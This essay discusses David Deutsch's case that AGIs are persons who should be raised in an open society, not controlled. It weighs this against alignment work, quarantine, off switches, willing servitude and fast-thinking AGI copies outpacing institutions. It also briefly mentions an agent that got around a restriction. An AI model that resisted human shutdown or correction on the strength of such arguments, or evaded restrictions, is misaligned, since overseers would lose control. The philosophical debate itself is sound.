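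Punishing dissent is coercion by any of the definitions. Unlike a fine for fraud, it does not leave people free to argue that the law is wrong. Deutsch does not object to punishment as such. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that robots would be too invulnerable to punish because they could restore themselves from a backup. Deutsch answers that copies are costly and that courts could fine a criminal AGI as they fine people. He compares an AGI that hides behind a backup to a gangster boss who sends minions to take the blame.

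If a program became a person partway through training, its developers might not notice when correcting an error had turned into punishing an opinion. Deutsch says that any testing during the creation of an AGI risks being "counterproductive, even immoral". But without tests, developers could hardly learn whether the new mind was dangerous or suffering.

Suppose developers keep a new AGI on an isolated computer while they study it, and it asks to leave. Refusing overrides its will, though it can still think and argue as it likes. Human societies sometimes do this to innocent people. A traveller exposed to a deadly infection may have to stay in quarantine, and we accept this if the risk is real, the period is short and someone independent can review the decision. Confining an AGI on similar terms would be coercive but perhaps still justified. Quarantine is hard to reconcile with a strict non-aggression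 principle, since the traveller has attacked nobody. It fits better with the principle of least coercion that Nielson mentions, which lets us weigh a fortnight's isolation against an epidemic. That principle would not justify confining an AGI indefinitely just to keep it useful.

Deutsch says that creating an AGI would be much more like raising a child than like ordinary programming. Häggström uses the same comparison against the argument that giving an AGI our values enslaves it. He thinks that argument would also make well-brought-up children slaves to their parents' values. The anonymous reader answered that it is wrong to deny freedom of thought to either an AGI or a child.

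Many people around Nielson's podcast would accept more of that than Häggström expects. Deutsch helped found Taking Children Seriously, a movement that rejects coercion in parenting. Nielson has interviewed Michael Golding, a psychiatric physician who supports it, and Logan Chipkin, who co-wrote a book about raising children without coercion. They already object to much of ordinary parenting, so the comparison won't embarrass them. But even the gentlest parents pass on values by example and discussion. If an AGI came to share humane values that way, it would be aligned in the usual sense without having been coerced. The third premise of the slavery argument is therefore false as a general claim, though it may be true of particular methods.

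Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive and now runs the alignment company Softmax, wants to move in roughly this direction. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, he argues that "systems of control" are fundamentally flawed and proposes "organic alignment", in which AI systems develop genuine care for the communities around them instead of following rigid rules. But care needs an initial motive to build on. Children have a strong interest in other people without their parents having to argue them into it. An AGI built like Byrnes's sociopath might follow every step of the discussion and still not care.

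### Willing servants

The slavery argument is hardest to apply to an AGI that enjoys serving. Its makers don't threaten it or lock it in, and it doesn't want another life. In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen observes that robot stories show a conflict between the fantasy of intelligent servants and guilt about a new form of slavery. The guilt often appears as a fear that miserable robots will revolt, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* A contented servant has no such reason to revolt, so most of the practical case against servitude disappears.

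In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends designing robots of human-level intelligence that want to serve human ends. The usual objection is that if this is permissible, engineering human beings to be eager servants should be too. Petersen replies that few ethical views can easily explain what is wrong even with the human case. A different design would have produced a different person, so the servant can't complain of having lost a better life. If the servant's life is worth living, it is hard to say who has been harmed.

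Other philosophers still think this is wrong. Chomanski (2019), in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, argues that it is unethical to create human-level agents programmed to be obedient servants. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AIs have moral status, designing them to serve us willingly would violate their autonomy. This kind of objection has an advantage over an argument from suffering because it applies even if the servant is happy.

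It does have to explain why an engineer's choice is worse than a gene's. Imagine a man who has always liked hard work and then discovers that, before he was born, a company arranged for him to like it so that it could save on wages. His daily experience is the same as that of someone who was simply born that way, but only he can complain that somebody chose his desires for their own benefit and could have chosen otherwise. Häggström's reply treats all unchosen goals alike, and I doubt the man would be satisfied to hear that everyone's goals come from somewhere.

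His complaint would be much weaker if he could think it over and quit after learning the truth, and the same goes for an AGI. Deutsch argues against creating a servant that can't conceive of another life. It is less clear what his argument implies about a servant that strongly wants to serve but can still hear the case against it and leave. A range of servants would fall between these two, able to leave only with enormous effort, like people with an addiction. A maker who gave a servant a desire that strong would hardly have left the choice open.

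An AGI has to start with some drives, so its maker cannot avoid choosing some. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that we would probably owe more to beings we created than to strangers, because we would be responsible for their existence. If that is right, a maker should choose drives more as a good parent would than as an employer would. By that standard, curiosity and sympathy are clearly acceptable, and Byrnes's aim of an AGI that isn't indifferent to human welfare seems acceptable too, but a delight in unpaid obedience is not. Humans would benefit from sympathetic AGIs, but parents also benefit from having kind children, and nobody thinks the kindness wrongs the child.

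## Can open societies and error correction replace alignment?

Deutsch thinks an AGI's conduct would depend mostly on the society it grew up in, as a human's does, and little on the drives it started with. He would therefore make AGIs safe by keeping that society free and making them members of it.

Popper thought political philosophers should ask how citizens can remove a bad ruler without bloodshed, rather than who should rule, because any ruler can turn out badly. In "Creative Blocks", on the Oxford Martin School's site, Deutsch changes the question about AGI in a similar way. He dismisses plans to make robots constitutionally unable to harm people, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. We want minds with good ideas to defeat minds with evil ones, he writes, but our conception of good "needs continual improvement". Anyone who built today's conception permanently into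 a machine would build in its mistakes too. So he asks how to organise a society that keeps improving our conception of good.

### From mistaken ideas to law-abiding AGIs

The argument starts from David Deutsch's claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* that "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." The blog post *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* admires the book but admits that this claim may sound absurd. If it is true, a dangerous aim is a kind of mistake. Deutsch holds that there are truths about morality as well as about planets, and that people approach both by guessing and criticising. The post explains that this is why Deutsch expects moral progress to accompany technical progress. Both need bold guesses and an environment in which others are free to criticise them.

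An AGI could join in, because a universal explainer can follow any criticism that a human can. It wouldn't be stuck with a goal such as turning the universe into paperclips. But somebody has to do the criticising, so Deutsch wants people to raise AGIs in their own culture, with the same rights as humans. In "Creative Blocks" he writes that "programming" an AGI that is already running amounts to education and to debate, "moral as well as factual". Most members of an open society keep their promises without thinking about punishment, and he sees no reason why AGIs raised there would be different.

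Deutsch expects some AGIs to turn out badly and would leave the courts to deal with them. He concludes only that AGIs would be no more dangerous than people. He compares the fear of rogue AGIs to the old fear that rebellious youths will grow up to reject their culture's values. He doesn't think unequal ability is a new problem either, since one exceptionally creative person can already be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm. He thinks the existential danger today lies in weapons held by the enemies of civilisation, and he counts both a mentally warped AGI and a mentally warped teenager as such weapons.

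*David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, an interview by an admirer who found his views on AI risk puzzling, covers these claims at length. The interviewer asks whether human and AGI values would converge, whether AGIs and teenagers present the same problem, and whether it matters which values an AGI starts with. These are the right questions to ask, but the interview's published outline doesn't include Deutsch's answers.

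### Where Nielson stands

Nielson doesn't share the fear of an imminent AI apocalypse. In their notes for Episode 139, "The Rational Doomers" (2026), he and Johansen call the prediction of doom a "pessimistic assertion" and ask why it appeals to people who consider themselves especially rational. But someone can reject that prediction without accepting Deutsch's account of why AGIs would be safe.

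The notes for episode 137, an interview with the critical rationalist Ray Scott Percival, come closest to endorsing a step of that account. Percival argues that people care about truth, and that good ideas therefore have an advantage over what Richard Dawkins called "mind viruses". The notes describe this as a simple idea with profound implications. But it is a claim about humans, and an AGI might or might not care about truth.

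Nielson has been more inclined to ask for tests of claims about the role of society. Deutsch divides societies into static ones, which suppress new ideas, and dynamic ones, which have a tradition of criticism. In episode 111 Nielson asked whether this theory could be made testable, and whether the distinction could be taken "down to the level of machine learning". The theory could use testing, because Deutsch calls the open society "the only stable kind of society", yet by his own account static societies lasted for thousands of centuries and open ones have existed for only a few. He presumably means that a static society collapses when it meets a problem its traditions can't handle. That may be right, but a defender would have to say how long an open society must last, and what it must survive, before it counts as more stable.

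Episode 133 is about *The Constitution of Knowledge* by Jonathan Rauch, a journalist and admirer of Popper. Rauch argues that objective knowledge depends on institutions and norms as much as on individuals. In science, journalism and law, nobody's claim should stand on authority alone, and everyone's should be open to criticism. If Rauch is right, being able to understand anything wouldn't make an AGI good at noticing its own mistakes. Human scientists aren't very good at that either, and rely on rivals to find them. An AGI that wants the truth would therefore have a reason to take part in human institutions. Bringing up one decent AGI also wouldn't be enough, because other people would still have to be able to check its work.

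Nielson's gene analogy in *AGI Alignment and Safety* is harder to reconcile with the proposal, because it suggests that a maker might give an AGI inborn motives. The sympathetic blogger instead uses genes to explain why Deutsch thinks the alignment problem is misconceived, arguing that genes don't permanently fix human goals, so no maker could permanently fix an AGI's. Even if the blogger is right, the maker's choices would still matter, along with upbringing and criticism.

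### Clever minds with bad aims

Many AI safety researchers accept what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, notes on a talk by Deutsch, a LessWrong user complains that Deutsch treats values like tools, so that holding the wrong ones makes someone weaker. The user calls this "Right Makes Might".

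Deutsch does believe something like this. He writes that forcing a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he cites the stagnation of prehistory as evidence. The AI researcher Kenneth Stanley made a related case in episode 96 of Nielson's show. Stanley thinks that pursuing a specific objective in a complex system can be counterproductive, and that people discover more by following what interests them. The notes include the question of whether Nielson could find a counterexample.

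Thousands of people on the Manhattan Project worked in secret towards a single weapon, and they were extremely inventive. Their end was fixed, but they were free to think about the means. The prehistoric societies Deutsch describes restricted thinking about both, so their stagnation is weak evidence about an AGI that thinks freely about everything except whether to give up its goal. Deutsch would reply that such a mind isn't a full AGI because it can't criticise its own objectives. That is a fair use of his definition, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

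Deutsch's claim that ignorance causes all evil doesn't help much here. The blogger tests it on a con artist who seduces an elderly widow to steal her retirement savings. She lacked knowledge, but he knew what he was doing. Deutsch can still say that somebody didn't know how to stop him, or that he didn't know how to live well. But if any missing knowledge counts, the claim is true of every evil, and we can't use it to predict whether a cleverer con artist would be kinder.

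Even people with ordinary sympathies can accept a moral argument without acting on it. Many agree with the case against factory farming but still eat cheap chicken. A critical rationalist who replied to the LessWrong notes expects this to change, because people who learn more about morality and reflect on what they do gradually come to want different things. That seems true of people who already want to be good, but not of Byrnes's sociopath.

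Deutsch's own history raises a problem here. He credits prehistoric people with fully human potential but says they were "monstrously inhuman" in what they actually thought. So the power to explain was compatible with cruelty, and on his account the culture of the Enlightenment finally made the difference. He also condemns the idea of evolving AGIs from simpler programs in a virtual world, partly because nobody knows how to keep a static culture from evolving there. An AGI's safety would then depend on which values it encountered first and how ready it was to adopt them, which are nearly the same things alignment researchers worry about.

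### Mistakes nobody survives

Trial and error lets scientists replace a refuted theory with a new one, but it works only if someone survives to learn from the error. It can't help a civilisation correct a policy that has killed everyone.

Good aims don't remove this danger, because knowledge gives people power whatever they intend to do with it. Early twentieth-century physics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons, and it's hard to see how anyone could have had the first without the second. A kind, law-abiding AGI might, with good intentions, publish a discovery that let a small group make something just as destructive. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Since one remedy would be mass surveillance, the LessWrong user suspects that Deutsch's talk was partly a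 response to illiberal readings of Bostrom's paper.

Deutsch has a good argument against giving up on making new knowledge. A society that does so can't deflect an asteroid or cure a new disease, so it will eventually face a problem it can't solve. He also doesn't expect the risks to end. According to the LessWrong notes, he thinks an endless series of shrinking risks, with a finite total, would be more beautiful than no new risks at all.

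The condition about the total matters a great deal. Write *p*₁ for the risk of extinction in the first century, *p*₂ for the risk in the second if civilisation survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…, and as long as no single risk is certain death, this stays above zero only if the risks add up to a finite number. Some invented figures show how different the outcomes can be:

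- **A constant 1% a century** leaves about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred centuries, and no chance of lasting for ever.
- **1%, then half of that, then a quarter,** and so on, leaves about a 98% chance of lasting for ever.
- With 1%, then a half of 1%, then a third of 1%, the risk also shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit. The long-run chance of survival is zero again, though it gets there very slowly.

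So an open society has to reduce its risks quickly as well as steadily. Deutsch would probably call such figures "prophecy", his word for predictions without a good explanation, because the real risks depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. But the same ignorance counts against assuming the total will be finite. The blogger notices that Deutsch seems to raise this objection most forcefully when the prediction is pessimistic.

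His general view of progress supports caution anyway. In Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he says that progress comes only through "piecemeal, tentative improvements". Popper favoured small reforms because people can see what went wrong and undo it. By that standard, a society should introduce AGIs a few at a time and not allow anyone to make ten thousand copies of one in the first week.

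### A million years of thinking in a year

Here is an illustration, again with invented numbers:

10,000 copies × 100 times human speed = 1,000,000 person-years of thinking per calendar year.

That isn't overwhelming by itself. Humanity lives eight billion person-years every year, and a city of a million people doesn't rule the world. The speed is harder to cope with than the total. A year-long trial would last a century for each copy, and a three-month public consultation would last twenty-five years. A copy that lobbied a legislature would have a hundred years to prepare for each annual session, which no legislature has had to deal with before.

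The comparison with teenagers is also weaker if AGIs think much faster than humans. Parents have years to argue with an adolescent, who is usually poorer and less experienced than they are. An AGI thinking a hundred times as fast as a human would do seven years' worth of human thinking, the span from thirteen to twenty, in under four weeks.

Deutsch calls the worry about hardware a fallacy, because humans could use the same technology and have relied on aids to thought since they invented writing and tallying. The LessWrong user objects that AGIs would outstrip us before anyone had worked out how to connect the "cognitive orthotics".

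The user is too confident about how fast that would happen, but right that the order of events matters. An AGI could move to a faster computer as soon as one was available. Speeding up a human brain would require an interface that nobody has built, followed by safety trials, surgery and a willing patient. Writing helps people store and check their ideas, but it doesn't make their neurons fire faster. Deutsch's reply shows that humans need not stay behind for ever, but it doesn't cover the years in between, when institutions built for human speed would have to deal with both kinds of mind.

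Copies of one AGI, however, would at first lack the variety of a human society. In episode 113 Nielson discussed the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who thinks a culture's collective mind may be far superior to any individual's. A city of a million people contains rivals, eccentrics and specialists who notice different things. Ten thousand copies would begin with the same ideas and blind spots, and would need time and separate experiences before they could criticise one another usefully. Their million person-years would therefore produce less than a million person-years of work by different people, and they would be more likely to make the same mistake at once.

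Deutsch's best reply is that AGIs could work in the institutions. If some were judges, auditors and journalists, courts could handle cases at the speed AGIs act. Humans would then depend on AGIs to police one another, much as the old depend on the young. That could work, provided the AGIs were varied enough to disagree and cared what happened to slower citizens. Because it relies on AGIs caring, this reply doesn't show that institutions could do without good motives in AGIs.

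"Creative Blocks" describes a case that even fast institutions could not handle. Deutsch imagines a rogue programmer who creates billions of different AGIs, all of them people with rights, and asks whether they would all get the vote. He leaves the question open. If they did, the programmer could decide any election by programming most of the voters. A society could hardly correct this afterwards by democratic means, so it would need a rule in advance about who may create new citizens and how many.

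### What alignment researchers do differently

The two approaches conflict little over systems that aren't people, since Deutsch doesn't object to controlling them. But there is no reliable test for whether a system is a person. The LessWrong user calls Deutsch's picture of AGI "utterly anthropomorphic" and would start from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given aims should choose. An engineer who isn't sure which description fits would want a plan that works for both.

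The two sides disagree less than they seem to about where an AGI's values should come from. The LessWrong user thinks Deutsch's demand that an AGI learn values, not simply receive them, matches what many alignment researchers are already trying to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines that are unsure what people value and keep learning it from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Neither idea makes today's morals permanent. Deutsch would still object that the machine is studying our values when it should be helping to improve them.

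Developers might meet part of that complaint by training a model on the reasons for a rule as well as on examples of good behaviour. Someone who understands why lying is wrong can handle cases that the examples didn't cover. But a model could also learn to recite the reasons without understanding them, and in "Creative Blocks" Deutsch quotes Popper's view that "there is no such thing as instruction from without". To find out which had happened, developers would have to test the model in situations very unlike its training and check whether it still behaved well and noticed when a reason didn't apply.

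Alignment researchers want to catch the worst errors before a system has the power to act on them. Deutsch distrusts testing a system during its creation and relies mainly on criticism and law once it is living among us. Aviation needs both early checks and later correction. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and investigators study the crashes that happen anyway. Without the investigations, regulators would keep approving the same faults, but nobody would accept learning from crashes as a substitute for certification.

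A sharper disagreement is about who may correct whom. A developer who keeps an off switch has the final say over the machine. Deutsch wants people and AGIs to be able to correct each other, because an AGI might be right about a moral question on which its makers were wrong, as slave owners were about slavery. But an open society can act without everyone's agreement. A judge can imprison a sincere dissenter, who can still appeal, publish and campaign to change the law. People could similarly keep the power to stop an AGI, as long as it could argue against the decision and sometimes win.

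Today's AI companies can practise some of this error correction without settling whether any machine is a person. If a developer publishes a report on an agent that got around a restriction, its competitors can look for the same fault in their own systems. Outside auditors can look for faults that the developer missed or would prefer not to disclose. By Rauch's standard, a company's assurance that its model is safe rests on authority until someone else can check it.
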